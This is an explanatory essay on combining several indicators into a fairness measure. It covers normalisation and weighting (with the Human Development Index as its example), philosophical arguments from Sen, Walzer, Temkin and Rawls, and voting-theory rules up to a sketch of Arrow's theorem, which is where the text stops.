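# Combining several indicators in a measure of fairness: unweighted averages, priority to the worst off, and weights

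## What does a fairness measure do, and what would it mean to privilege one indicator?

A fairness measure is a procedure for turning information about a society, an institution or an algorithm into a judgment of how fair or just it is. The information consists of indicators, which are measured quantities that bear on fairness, such as a poverty rate or the gap between two groups in how often courts grant them bail. A measure that uses several indicators is multi-valued, and a formula often combines them into one number, the combined score. Statisticians call such numbers composite indicators or composite indices. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160.

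Most of these indices measure human development, wellbeing or poverty, and few have "fairness" in their names. They still show how a fairness measure works, because combining several standards of justice into one score requires the same choices. A well-documented example is the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which combines health, education and income for each country.

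### From raw figures to a score

The OECD divides the work into ten steps, including filling gaps in the data and testing how much the results depend on the builder's choices. The formula itself comes from choosing, normalising, weighting and combining the indicators.

The first step is to choose indicators, usually starting with dimensions, which are groups of indicators about the same aspect of fairness, such as education or health. Whether an indicator can be dropped depends on how the indicators relate to what they measure. In a reflective model, they are signs of one hidden quantity. A doctor who takes a temperature under the tongue and again under the arm, for example, can drop either reading and still measure body temperature. In a formative model, the indicators together make up the concept, so dropping one changes what is measured. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices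 of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) adopts the formative model for wellbeing and describes this as a conceptual choice, which data could not settle. The same choice arises for fairness. If equal treatment in court and a say in government are both parts of justice, an indicator of one cannot replace an indicator of the other.

Indicators come in different units, and nobody can sensibly add years of life to dollars. Normalisation puts them on one scale, usually from 0 to 1. The most familiar method needs two goalposts, the values of the indicator that the builder sets to 0 and to 1:

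normalised value = (actual value − value set to 0) / (value set to 1 − value set to 0)

The HDI's goalposts for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years. In the worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years, which gives (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Setting goalposts involves judgment; UNDP chose 20 years because no country fell below it in the twentieth century, and 85 as a realistic aspiration. For national income per person, UNDP uses $100 and $75,000 and takes logarithms first, reasoning that each further dollar does less to expand what people can do and be. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries exceeded that ceiling in 2023.

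Weighting settles how much each normalised indicator counts. The commonest formula for a combined score is the weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here x₁ to xₙ are the normalised indicators and w₁ to wₙ are their stated weights. If every weight is 1/n, the formula gives the unweighted average, the sum of the indicators divided by their number. This name is a little misleading because, as the OECD points out, equal weighting is still a choice of weights. Kovacic, in *Weighting methods*, a training course of the Joint Research Centre, distinguishes weights as statements of importance from weights as trade-offs between indicators. In a weighted average they work as trade-offs. Suppose one indicator has a weight of 0.4 and another a weight of 0.2. A loss of 0.1 on the first then lowers the score by 0.04, and a gain of 0.2 on the second offsets it. Anyone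 who builds a measure with these weights accepts that trade-off, even if they meant the weights only to express importance.

The last operation is combining the indicators, and a weighted average is only one way to do it. The HDI uses two methods. Within education, UNDP takes the ordinary average of two schooling indicators (0.578 and 0.213 for Benin, which gives 0.396). Across health, education and income, it multiplies the three values and takes the cube root, which gives Benin 0.515. An ordinary average of the same three values would be about 0.525. The difference is small for Benin but grows as a country's results become more uneven.

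### Three invented systems

A made-up example illustrates the effect of these choices. It has three political systems and four indicators of fairness, which are normalised so that 1 is best.

| System | Material security | Access to education | Equal treatment in court | Political voice | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
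| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

System A has middling scores on all four indicators. People in B are mostly prosperous, well educated and given fair trials, but they have almost no say in how they are governed. People in C have a say and equal treatment in the courts, but poor material security. The unweighted average is 0.70 for both B, (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4, and C, (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 4, and it is lower for A. Other ways of combining the same twelve numbers rank the three systems differently, and some put A first.

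Ties of this sort also occur in published indices. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low human development score 0.62 on it and those with very high human development score 0.61, "with different strengths", but a reader can't tell from the scores what those strengths are.

### Across people and across indicators

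Each figure in the table, such as the 0.9 for material security in B, already summarises the circumstances of a whole population. Producing that figure requires aggregation across people, which concerns how one good is spread among them. Aggregation across indicators starts from the finished figures and concerns how several goods or standards combine. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both use averages, minimums and weights.

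Decancq and Lugo (2009), in *Measuring Inequality of Well-Being with a Correlation-Sensitive Multidimensional Gini Index*, use a grid with one row for each person and one column for each dimension of well-being. An analyst can summarise each column first, measuring how income, health and education are each distributed, and then combine the summaries. Or the analyst can start with the rows, working out how well each person's life is going overall, and then aggregate across people.

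The order of the two stages matters, as Foster and Lokshin show in *Multidimensional Inequality* with an example of two people and two goods. In one situation, the first person has both goods in full and the second has neither. In the other, each person has one good in full and lacks the other. The situations look identical if we consider one good at a time, because each good belongs wholly to one person. But if we take a simple average of each person's goods, the two people's averages are 1 and 0 in the first situation and 0.5 each in the second. An analyst who first summarises each good across people loses this difference and cannot recover it in the second stage.

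Decancq and Lugo had in mind Russia after the Soviet collapse, where access to social services came to depend more and more on a household's ability to pay, so income, health and education became more closely correlated. Income inequality peaked in 1998 and then fell. Someone who followed income alone would have seen an improvement after that year, and even someone who followed all three indicators separately would have missed that, increasingly, the same households were falling behind on all three. This is why they prefer to aggregate along the rows first.

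The data often do not allow it. Row-first aggregation needs every dimension for the same person, and UNDP notes that for many countries no single survey supplies this. Its inequality-adjusted HDI therefore takes the columns first. For each dimension it computes a measure of inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson devised:

A = 1 − g/μ

where μ is the ordinary mean across people and g is the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product of their amounts). If everyone has the same amount, the two means coincide and A is 0. For two people with 2 and 8 years of schooling, μ is 5 and g is 4, so A is 0.2. UNDP multiplies the dimension's value by 1 − A and then combines the three reduced values across dimensions. In Nepal the adjustment lowers the education value from 0.534 to 0.320 and the whole index from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of nearly 30 per cent. UNDP concedes that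 this index cannot register overlapping disadvantage, which is what the example of the two people and two goods turns on.

No choice of weights across indicators can therefore make up for missing information about how people within a country differ. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues observe that a rule for combining indicators receives only one value per indicator and country. System A's 0.6 for material security might mean that everybody is moderately secure, or that 60 per cent of the population is fully secure and the rest destitute. The average of the four indicators would be 0.60 either way. The lowest indicator also may not identify the worst-off people. Political voice is the lowest figure in B, but the people who fare worst there may be the few who have not shared in its general prosperity. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it,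 gives priority to people like these, not to the lowest indicator.

### Ways of privileging an indicator

The simplest way to privilege an indicator is to use it alone. In the weighted average, this means giving it a weight of 1 and every other indicator a weight of 0.

An analyst who gives political voice lexical priority ranks systems by political voice and consults the other indicators only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when they share the first. The best-known use of the idea in political philosophy is John Rawls's. He ranked the basic liberties strictly ahead of his other requirements of justice, and *The Priority of Liberty*, a chapter on his theory, examines three arguments he gave for doing so. Rawls was ordering principles, though, and once a society satisfies one principle, the next one applies. A finely measured indicator has no such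 point of satisfaction unless the analyst adds a threshold. No column of the table contains a tie, so lexical priority for any of the four indicators ranks A, B and C exactly as that indicator would alone. This will be the usual outcome with data to three decimal places, because ties will be rare.

Giving one indicator a larger stated weight is a milder way to privilege it. The other indicators still affect the score in every comparison, and enough improvement in them can outweigh a loss on the favoured one. Because the weight is stated, critics can see the preference and ask the measure's builder to justify it.

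An indicator can also have a larger effective weight, or actual influence on scores and ranks, than anyone intended. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) compared the weights in the formulas of existing indices with a statistical measure of each variable's influence. They found that the two hardly ever match, because social and economic variables have different variances and are correlated with one another. So someone building an index may privilege one indicator while believing that all of them count equally.

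A rule privileges no indicator if it is symmetric, meaning that its result stays the same when the indicators swap their values. If B's 0.2 for political voice and 0.9 for material security are swapped, the unweighted average is still 0.70. A rule that scores each system by its lowest indicator is also symmetric, because B gets 0.2 whichever indicator has that value. One indicator determines the whole score under this rule, but only because it is the lowest, and any of the four could have been. Symmetry therefore rules out favouring an indicator by name, but still allows an indicator to have a great deal of influence because of its value.

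Whether a fairness measure should be symmetric across indicators is a separate question. Decancq and Lugo require symmetry across people, to ensure that individuals are treated impartially, but not across dimensions, because one might want to give some of them priority. This seems right, since only people have a claim to impartial treatment. Treating indicators alike therefore needs a different justification, perhaps that there is no good reason to rank them, and anyone who thinks there is such a reason can challenge it.

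### Two meanings of "one quantity"

A combined score is a single number, but it is not one of the indicators. B and C, for example, both have a combined score of 0.70, and neither has an indicator with that value. The advice not to reduce fairness to one quantity can therefore mean two things. It may mean that no single indicator should stand for the rest, which allows the unweighted average. Or it may mean that the indicators should not be combined at all, which rules out the unweighted average along with every other formula for combining them.

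Some people do hold the stricter view. The OECD quotes a description of two camps. The "aggregators" think that a summary figure can capture something real and will attract the attention of the press and policy makers, while the "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they find any weighting arbitrary. According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, the 2026 final report of the United Nations' expert group on alternatives to GDP presented a dashboard, a set of indicators side by side, and proposed no composite index. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. None of the three systems in the table, A, B and C, dominates another, so someone who will neither combine the indicators nor privilege one has no way to rank the systems.

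## What goes wrong when one indicator stands for fairness as a whole?

A single indicator will rank A, B and C even though none of them dominates another. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, two nineteenth-century utilitarians, argued on similar grounds that morality needs one ultimate standard. Precepts of justice conflict, and Mill thought that only a single standard above them could settle the conflicts. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejects utilitarianism but counts having a single standard among its great attractions.

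The trouble is that each of the four indicators, used alone, ranks the three systems differently.

| Indicator used alone | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Material security | B, A, C |
| Access to education | B, C, A |
| Equal treatment in court | C, B, A |
| Political voice | C, A, B |

Ranking the systems by material security gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by political voice. System A, which has no very low figure, does not come first on any indicator. Whoever chooses the indicator in effect decides which system comes first, and needs a reason for choosing it other than that it produces a ranking.

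### Parts that a single indicator leaves out

How much the choice matters depends on whether the indicators are signs of fairness, as in the reflective model, or parts of it, as in the formative one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues write the reflective model, with η for the hidden quantity, as

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here λᵢ is the strength of the link and εᵢ is an error. One indicator with a strong link and a small error would do, and adding others would only reduce the noise. Their equation for the formative model is

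η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

The γs are coefficients and ζ is an error term. Keeping only x₁ is the same as setting all the other coefficients to zero, so B's 0.9 for material security would accurately measure one part of fairness and leave out the rest.

One objection is that the formative model may not fit. Perhaps, as the reflective model assumes, one hidden quality, such as a government's respect for its citizens, produces good results on all four indicators. If so, the indicators should rise and fall together, and a system like B, with 0.9 on one and 0.2 on another, should be rare. Strong correlation would make a single indicator a tolerable shortcut, but it would not prove the reflective model right, because separate parts of fairness can also happen to move together.

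The coverage argument is a good reason not to drop a part of fairness altogether. It doesn't help determine how large that part's coefficient should be, because the γs in the formative model don't have to be equal.

### Equality of what?

Coverage matters only if fairness has several parts, which a defender of a single indicator may deny. The economist Amartya Sen made the most influential argument that it does. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) examines three quantities that a theory of justice might equalise: marginal utility (the extra well-being a person would get from one more unit of income), total utility, and what Rawls calls primary goods (things such as rights, opportunities and income that people want whatever else they want).

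In Sen's test case, a fixed amount of income is divided between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 units of income, the non-disabled person's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled person's is half the square root of his.

| Rule | Disabled person's income | Other person's income |
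|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of utility | 20 | 80 |
| Equalise total utility | 80 | 20 |
| Equalise primary goods | 50 | 50 |

Maximising the sum requires equal marginal utilities, and with these numbers that happens only when the other person has four times as much income as the disabled person. The disabled person then has less income and also gets less utility from it. Equal primary goods give him nothing extra for his disability. Equal total utility does, but Sen then gives him a cheerful disposition. Suppose this adds about 3.5 to his utility at every level of income. An even split now gives the two people equal utility, so equalising total utility gives him nothing extra either, and maximising the sum still leaves him with 20.

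If he nevertheless has a claim to help, Sen argues, it must rest on something that none of the three quantities measures. Sen proposes basic capabilities, which are what a person is able to do, such as move about, meet nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. He concludes that even combining the three quantities would not suffice, because the relevant information is missing from all of them. A measure with ten indicators can also leave out information needed to judge fairness.

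The argument relies on the judgment that the cheerful man still has a claim, which some utilitarians would reject. Sen calls equality of capabilities a partial guide and says that the other kinds of equality may still matter. He also admits that anyone applying his idea must weight different capabilities against each other, and he expects the weights to vary with a society's conventions.

### Goods with rules of their own

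The political philosopher Michael Walzer reached pluralism by a different route in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that different social goods call for different principles of distribution, depending on what each good means to the community. Wielinga's *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* explains that if a community understands health care as something people need, need should determine who gets it. If wealth determines it instead, Walzer calls this the tyranny of money over health care. A good is dominant if it determines the distribution of many others. Walzer's ideal, complex equality, allows some people to have more money and others more political power, so long as an advantage in one sphere doesn't undercut anyone's standing in another. Some influence between spheres is legitimate, as when employers take account of education.

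To detect tyranny in this sense, an analyst would need evidence about the connection between wealth and health, such as whether rich patients get better treatment than poor patients with the same illness. A figure for wealth inequality does not provide that evidence, even alongside a separate figure for health.

Walzer also thought that pursuing equality in one good could damage another. Arneson sets out the reasoning in *Against "Complex Equality"*. Market exchange soon upsets an equal distribution of money, so a government that wanted to preserve it would have to monitor the results and redistribute often. That would take a powerful state, and anyone seeking a monopoly of political power would want to control it. In the example, a government that cared only about material equality might end up with a very low figure for political voice. This prediction about politics would need historical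 evidence to support it.

The theory also has weaknesses. Wielinga doubts that large, diverse societies share an understanding of many goods, and points out that race and gender are not social goods, so discrimination on those grounds is not central to the theory. *The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) uses the examples of medical care and social security to argue that separate spheres cannot by themselves explain complex equality, because citizens must also judge where one sphere ends and another begins.

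Walzer's pluralism is also of limited help to someone building a measure. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, nobody needs an overall comparison of individuals across the spheres if the boundaries between them hold. That counts against a combined score as much as against a single indicator.

### Conflicts within one kind of equality

An analyst who has settled on one good, such as income, still has choices to make. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, treats equality as a part of fairness that concerns whether some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He asks which of three situations is worst in this respect. In the first, most people are well off and a few are badly off. In the second, half are well off and half are badly off. In the third, a few are well off and most are badly off. The gap between the two groups is the same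 in all three.

Temkin finds plausible reasons for three conflicting answers. The situations may seem to get better, because in the first one a few people bear the whole burden, much as bullying seems especially unfair when the bully singles out a few victims. They may seem to get worse, because more and more people are badly off. This may be why audiences so often named medieval Europe when Temkin asked them for the worst periods of inequality in history. Or they may seem to get worse and then better, because the first and last situations are both close to perfect equality.

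The conflict is easy to reproduce with 100 people. In this example, each person in the worse-off group has a complaint, and its size is the number of people who are better off.

| Situation | People with a complaint | Size of each complaint | Number × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Middle | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Last | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Each of the three columns of figures gives a different ranking, so using a single index of income inequality favours one view of what is bad about inequality. Designers of algorithms face a related problem, since several common criteria of fairness cannot all be met at once in most real cases.

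Temkin counts at least twelve such aspects of inequality, though he does not find them all equally appealing. Among kinds of equality, he gives a large role to equality of welfare but also counts equality of opportunity. To show why both count, he compares two societies with the same unequal distribution of welfare. In one, a hereditary aristocracy holds the best positions, and in the other, everyone is born with an equal chance of holding them. Most people would think the second society better, for a reason that an indicator of welfare alone cannot capture. A pluralist can accept this and still give welfare more weight than opportunity.

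### Taking sides between conceptions of justice

People may accept that fairness has several parts and still disagree about how important each one is. Rawls distinguishes the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it. People with different conceptions can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. An official who ranks countries by material security alone has settled both questions, and the view that justice requires a say in government has no effect on the ranking.

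Self-interest also usually influences the choice of indicator. According to Rawls, people with more ability and education tend to stress skill and training when deciding what wages are fair, while those without these advantages stress need. Governments have a similar motive. B's rulers would presumably want international comparisons to use material security, and C's would prefer political voice.

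In *Social progress*, a chapter written for an international panel of scholars, Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues (2017) argue for assessing societies by many values, including freedom, solidarity and security, partly out of respect for reasonable disagreement. They consider any one-dimensional model of progress too simple. They also expect people to disagree about the weights, which limits what the argument can establish. Rawls calls the assignment of weights "an essential and not a minor part" of a conception of justice. If he is right, choosing an unweighted average also means taking a position on justice. Someone who believes that political liberty comes first can object to a weight of one quarter for political voice, though less strongly than to a weight of zero.

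Equal weights might still be a reasonable compromise between people who disagree. If four people each want a different indicator to decide everything, and they agree to average their preferred weights, each indicator gets 0.25. But if three out of five people want political voice to decide everything, it gets 0.6. Disagreement leads to equal weights only if each indicator has equal support, or if the procedure counts each conception of justice equally, however many people hold it. Of the arguments against a single indicator, the argument from disagreement comes closest to justifying equal weights, but it needs one of these assumptions.

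### What happens when the indicator becomes a target

Publishing a measure can change the behaviour of the people it ranks. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policy makers rely on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in the same decade that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

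From 1996, Chicago put public elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in a reading test. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the city's test records for classrooms with unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and found that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

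A single target can distort policy even if everyone is honest. In a population of 1,000 with a poverty line of $3 a day, 100 people might live on $2.90, another 100 on $1, and everyone else above the line. A government with $10 a day to spend could give ten cents to each person on $2.90 and cut the poverty rate from 20 to 10 per cent. If it gave the money to the people on $1, the rate would stay at 20 per cent. A second indicator, the total shortfall below the line, would fall by $10 a day in either case. Using both indicators would weaken the incentive to neglect the poorest but not remove it.

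Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one if the same trick does not improve them all. However, a government that wants a better combined score will work on whichever indicator raises it with the least effort. This is a reason not to give a large weight to an indicator that officials can easily manipulate, which may mean using unequal weights.

### Rawls's order of priority

All these arguments are compatible with a measure that uses several indicators but gives one far more influence than the rest. Rawls's theory is the most developed defence of something like this. His first principle gives each person an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that everyone can have. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, in particular the least advantaged, and only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.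 The first principle has lexical priority over the second.

Rawls wants to rule out exchanges in which people give up some political rights for a large economic return. B looks like the product of such an exchange. An unweighted average allows it, because B's prosperity makes up for its lack of political voice, whereas for Rawls no amount of prosperity could. He admits that a lexical order seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment" and that in general it cannot be strictly correct, but he defends it as an approximation that holds under certain social conditions.

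Rawls gives liberty priority, but measuring fairness by his principles would still take several indicators. The basic liberties include the vote, freedom of speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest, so two of the four indicators in the example, political voice and equal treatment in court, bear on his first principle. Access to education bears on fair opportunity, and material security on the position of the least advantaged. The liberties can also conflict, and Rawls expects a society to adjust them to form one system, which requires judging their relative importance even within the category that has priority.

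In a rough version of the theory that uses thresholds, the ranking depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose a system satisfies the requirements of liberty and opportunity if it scores at least 0.6 on political voice, equal treatment and education, and that the systems that pass are then ranked by material security. B fails on political voice. A and C both pass, and A comes first because its material security is 0.6 and C's is 0.3. If the threshold is 0.8, only C passes. Political voice doesn't settle the ranking by itself at either threshold.

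### The index problem

Rawls also gives priority to the expectations of the least advantaged group. Under his difference principle, economic inequalities are just only if they improve that group's prospects. The principle appears to depend on a single quantity, and it requires much less measurement. Once analysts have identified the worst-off position, they only need to determine which arrangement makes it better, not how far it lies below the others.

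A person's expectations, in Rawls's sense, are an index of primary goods. Economists took some time to realise that his principle concerns these goods and not utilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Because there are several primary goods, combining them raises what philosophers call the index problem. As Wolff (2013) explains in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, an arrangement that dominates another is clearly better, but when one offers more income and the other more power, somebody has to decide how much income makes up for the loss of power.

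Rashid (2017), in *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice*, gives a numerical example with three goods. A person with (3, 5, 3) is clearly better off than a person with (2, 4, 1), because the first has more of every good. But whether (3, 5, 3) is better than (4, 4, 4) depends on how the goods are weighted. If they count equally, the totals are 11 and 12, so the person with (3, 5, 3) is worse off. If the second good counts three times, the totals are 21 and 20, so the person with (4, 4, 4) is worse off. The weights therefore determine whose prospects a society should improve under the difference principle.

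Rawls replies first that the equal liberties and fair opportunity take priority over the other goods and so are left out of the index, which then covers mainly income, wealth and the powers attached to positions of authority. He adds that the index is needed only for the least advantaged, and that one can construct it by asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. Rashid objects that this is circular, because identifying the least advantaged already requires an index. The objection is sound where one group has less income and another has less authority. It is weaker where one group has less of everything, and Rawls thinks that better-off groups often have more of each good.

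Rashid reports that Rawls, in his later work, left the index to the stage at which a society makes its laws. Rashid thinks this sacrifices impartiality, because legislators know more than the parties who choose the basic principles behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society. But the extra knowledge Rawls allows legislators is of general social and economic facts, and they could have it without knowing how they themselves would gain.

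A more serious difficulty is where the weights should come from. Rashid cites Arneson's view that they can come only from a judgment about what is good for people regardless of their own opinions, or from people's own assessments of their welfare. Rawls wanted to avoid both. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, finds Rawls's directions for the index inadequate and proposes a version of the difference principle without one. This version uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, so some prospects remain unranked.

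Rawls's strict priorities reduce the number of goods that must be weighed against each other, but more than one remains. Sen says that capabilities present a comparable problem, so replacing primary goods with capabilities would not avoid it.

### Well-being as the only ultimate concern

Welfarists answer pluralism more directly. Welfarism, as Sen defines it, is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it. Welfarists include utilitarians, who add up the utilities, and those who judge a society by the utility of its worst-off member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that advocates of welfare-based principles do not think material goods and services should be the primary concern of distribution. On this view, education, income and political voice matter only so far as they affect well-being,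 so the separate indicators measure different means to that one end.

If welfarism is correct, it removes the main philosophical reason for counting several things as parts of fairness. There is still a practical reason to use several indicators, because well-being is hard to observe. Richardson and colleagues describe how economists use GDP per head as a stand-in for the satisfaction of preferences, and the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for well-being. Either stand-in can be inaccurate, and an analyst with only one indicator may not notice. Most welfarists will therefore want several indicators as evidence. They also have a principled way to weight the indicators, by how much each contributes to well-being, and no reason to expect the contributions to be equal.

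Sen objects that well-being is not all that matters. He gives the example of a woman who demands the same pay as men because she does the same job. She need not show that she is less happy than they are. He also takes up Rawls's point about people who enjoy discriminating against others. A welfarist must count that pleasure according to its intensity, like any other. Sen notes that giving it even slightly less weight than other pleasures of the same intensity already departs from welfarism, so a critic need not regard it as worthless.

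A welfarist can reply that discrimination usually makes people unhappy, and that a broad enough idea of well-being would include fair treatment. Temkin, for example, uses "welfare" in a technical sense that covers most of what Sen means by capabilities, freedom and agency. The broader definition makes welfarism more plausible, but it brings back the index problem, because someone has to decide how to weigh freedom against enjoyment.

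### Poverty as a precondition

The remaining case for privileging one indicator is that people cannot make use of anything else until they have escaped poverty. Sen argues, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, that people can have any number of rights and still not be free to live with full self-respect if, like many of the world's poor, they suffer from parasites such as tapeworm. Rawls accepted a version of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), allowing that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before even the equal liberties. The Social Justice Index, a ranking of countries, gives poverty prevention triple weight.

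If people need material security before they can use their other rights, that supports using a threshold more than giving material security a permanently larger weight. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 may make the vote and the courts usable for many people, but it does not follow that a rise from 0.8 to 1 deserves the same extra credit. The case for extra weight also depends on what the other indicators measure. If C's 0.8 for political voice records only that its citizens have the legal right to vote, it may overstate their influence, and extra weight on material security could correct for this. If the figure records how far poor people actually take part in politics and get results, it already includes the effect of poverty, and the extra weight would count that effect twice.

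Material security can also depend on political voice. Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because a government that must face voters and newspapers has a strong incentive to prevent one. If he is right, B's weak political voice puts its material security at risk, and its current score of 0.9 for material security does not reflect that risk.

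## Can indicators be combined without letting one of them decide?

An analyst who is unwilling to favor any indicator needs a rule that uses all of them. Voting theory is a good place to look for one, because choosing such a rule resembles designing an election. The indicators correspond to voters and the systems to candidates. Each indicator gives a ranking of the systems, and the rule has to combine those rankings into one.

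### Ranking only where the indicators agree

The most cautious rule ranks one system above another only if the first dominates the second. Sen made this rule part of a more general method, the intersection approach, in which the analyst accepts only the comparisons on which all reasonable standards of assessment agree and leaves the rest open. Sen was content with an incomplete ranking because he thought ideas such as inequality are too ambiguous to support a complete one.

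Under this rule a single indicator can block a ranking, but it cannot put a system ahead by itself. A, B and C therefore remain unranked. B cannot rank above A because A leads it on political voice, and C cannot because A leads it on material security. B and C cannot be ranked against each other because each leads on two indicators.

A lead of 0.01 blocks a ranking as effectively as a lead of 0.5. Blocking also becomes more likely as the analyst adds indicators. If the indicators were independent and there were no ties, the chance that one of two systems dominated the other would be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n indicators. That is one in eight for four indicators and one in 512 for ten. Real indicators are often positively correlated, which makes dominance more common.

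Sen's approach settles more comparisons if the standards are sets of weights instead of single indicators. Suppose everyone agrees to use a weighted average that gives each of the four indicators a weight of at least 0.2, but they disagree about how to divide the remaining 0.2. A scores 0.60 whatever the weights. C's lowest possible score is 0.62, when all the remaining weight goes to material security, so C ranks above A. B's lowest possible score is 0.60, so B is never worse than A. B and C remain unranked, because some permitted weights favour B and others favour C.

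Another way to get a complete ranking is to treat two systems as tied whenever neither dominates the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, this gives a verdict on every pair, but the verdicts may be inconsistent with one another. For example, A dominates a system that scores 0.5 on every indicator. B neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them, so it ties with both, even though A is better than the other system.

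### Counting indicators as votes

Majority rule ranks one system above another if more indicators favour it. B and C both beat A by three indicators to one and tie with each other. The unweighted average gives the same ranking. Majority rule can fail with other figures. Suppose three indicators rank three systems, X, Y and Z, as follows.

| Indicator | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
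| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | Z, X, Y |

X ranks above Y on indicators 1 and 3, Y ranks above Z on indicators 1 and 2, and Z ranks above X on indicators 2 and 3. Each system loses to another by two indicators to one, so none is best. Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Three indicators can rank three systems without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If all combinations of rankings are equally likely, cycles become more common as the number of indicators and systems grows.

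Cycles cause particular difficulty when an index tracks change over time. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives an example with three pollutants.

| Period | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise between periods 1 and 2, and two rise between periods 2 and 3, so by majority rule pollution gets worse both times. Yet two of the three are lower in period 3 than in period 1, so by the same rule pollution improves between periods 1 and 3.

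The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each system points for its place in each indicator's ranking and adding them up. But how two systems rank relative to each other can depend on a third. Suppose there is a fourth system, D, with 0.2 for material security, 0.7 for education, 0.7 for equal treatment in court and 0.1 for political voice. If first place earns three points, second place two and third place one, B and C have nine points each. D's political voice then rises to 0.5, which puts D ahead of B on that indicator. B drops to eight points and C stays at nine, so C now ranks above B although neither system's indicators have changed. Welsch thinks this hardly matters for ranking a fixed list of countries, but it does matter for tracking progress, where every new year adds another item to the list.

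### Arrow's theorem for indicators

The economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a good voting rule should meet and asked which rules meet them, rather than testing rules one at a time. He was writing about combining people's preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his result also applies to a single decision maker combining several criteria. For indicators, the conditions are as follows.

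| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the indicators. |
| Ordering | The overall ranking covers every pair of systems and contains no cycles. |
| Weak Pareto | If every indicator ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how each indicator ranks X and Y. |
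| Non-dictatorship | There is no indicator whose strict rankings always prevail. |

The dominance rule fails the ordering condition because it leaves some pairs of systems unranked, and majority rule fails it because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence. Arrow proved that if there are at least three systems, every rule fails at least one of the five conditions. A rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship must therefore rank systems according to a single indicator whenever that indicator distinguishes between them.

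Lexical priority for political voice is a dictatorship in this sense, even though the other indicators can break ties. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, considers a similar rule for choosing between scientific theories, under which fit with the data always comes first. He objects that data contain noise, so the theory with the best fit is not always the best theory. The same objection applies to indicators. If political voice is measured by a survey, a difference of 0.001 may be due to sampling error, but it would override large differences in all the other indicators.

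The proof shows how one indicator gains this power. A group of indicators is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one system above another, the overall ranking does too, regardless of the other indicators.

1. The group of all the indicators is decisive, because of weak Pareto.

2. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose X ranks above Y overall whenever a certain group puts it there and all the other indicators put Y above X. Let the group rank the systems X, Y, Z, and let the other indicators put Y first, with X and Z in either order. X is then above Y overall by assumption, and Y is above Z by weak Pareto, so X is above Z. How the other indicators ranked X and Z made no difference, and by independence the position of Y makes none either. The group therefore settles X against Z as well, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

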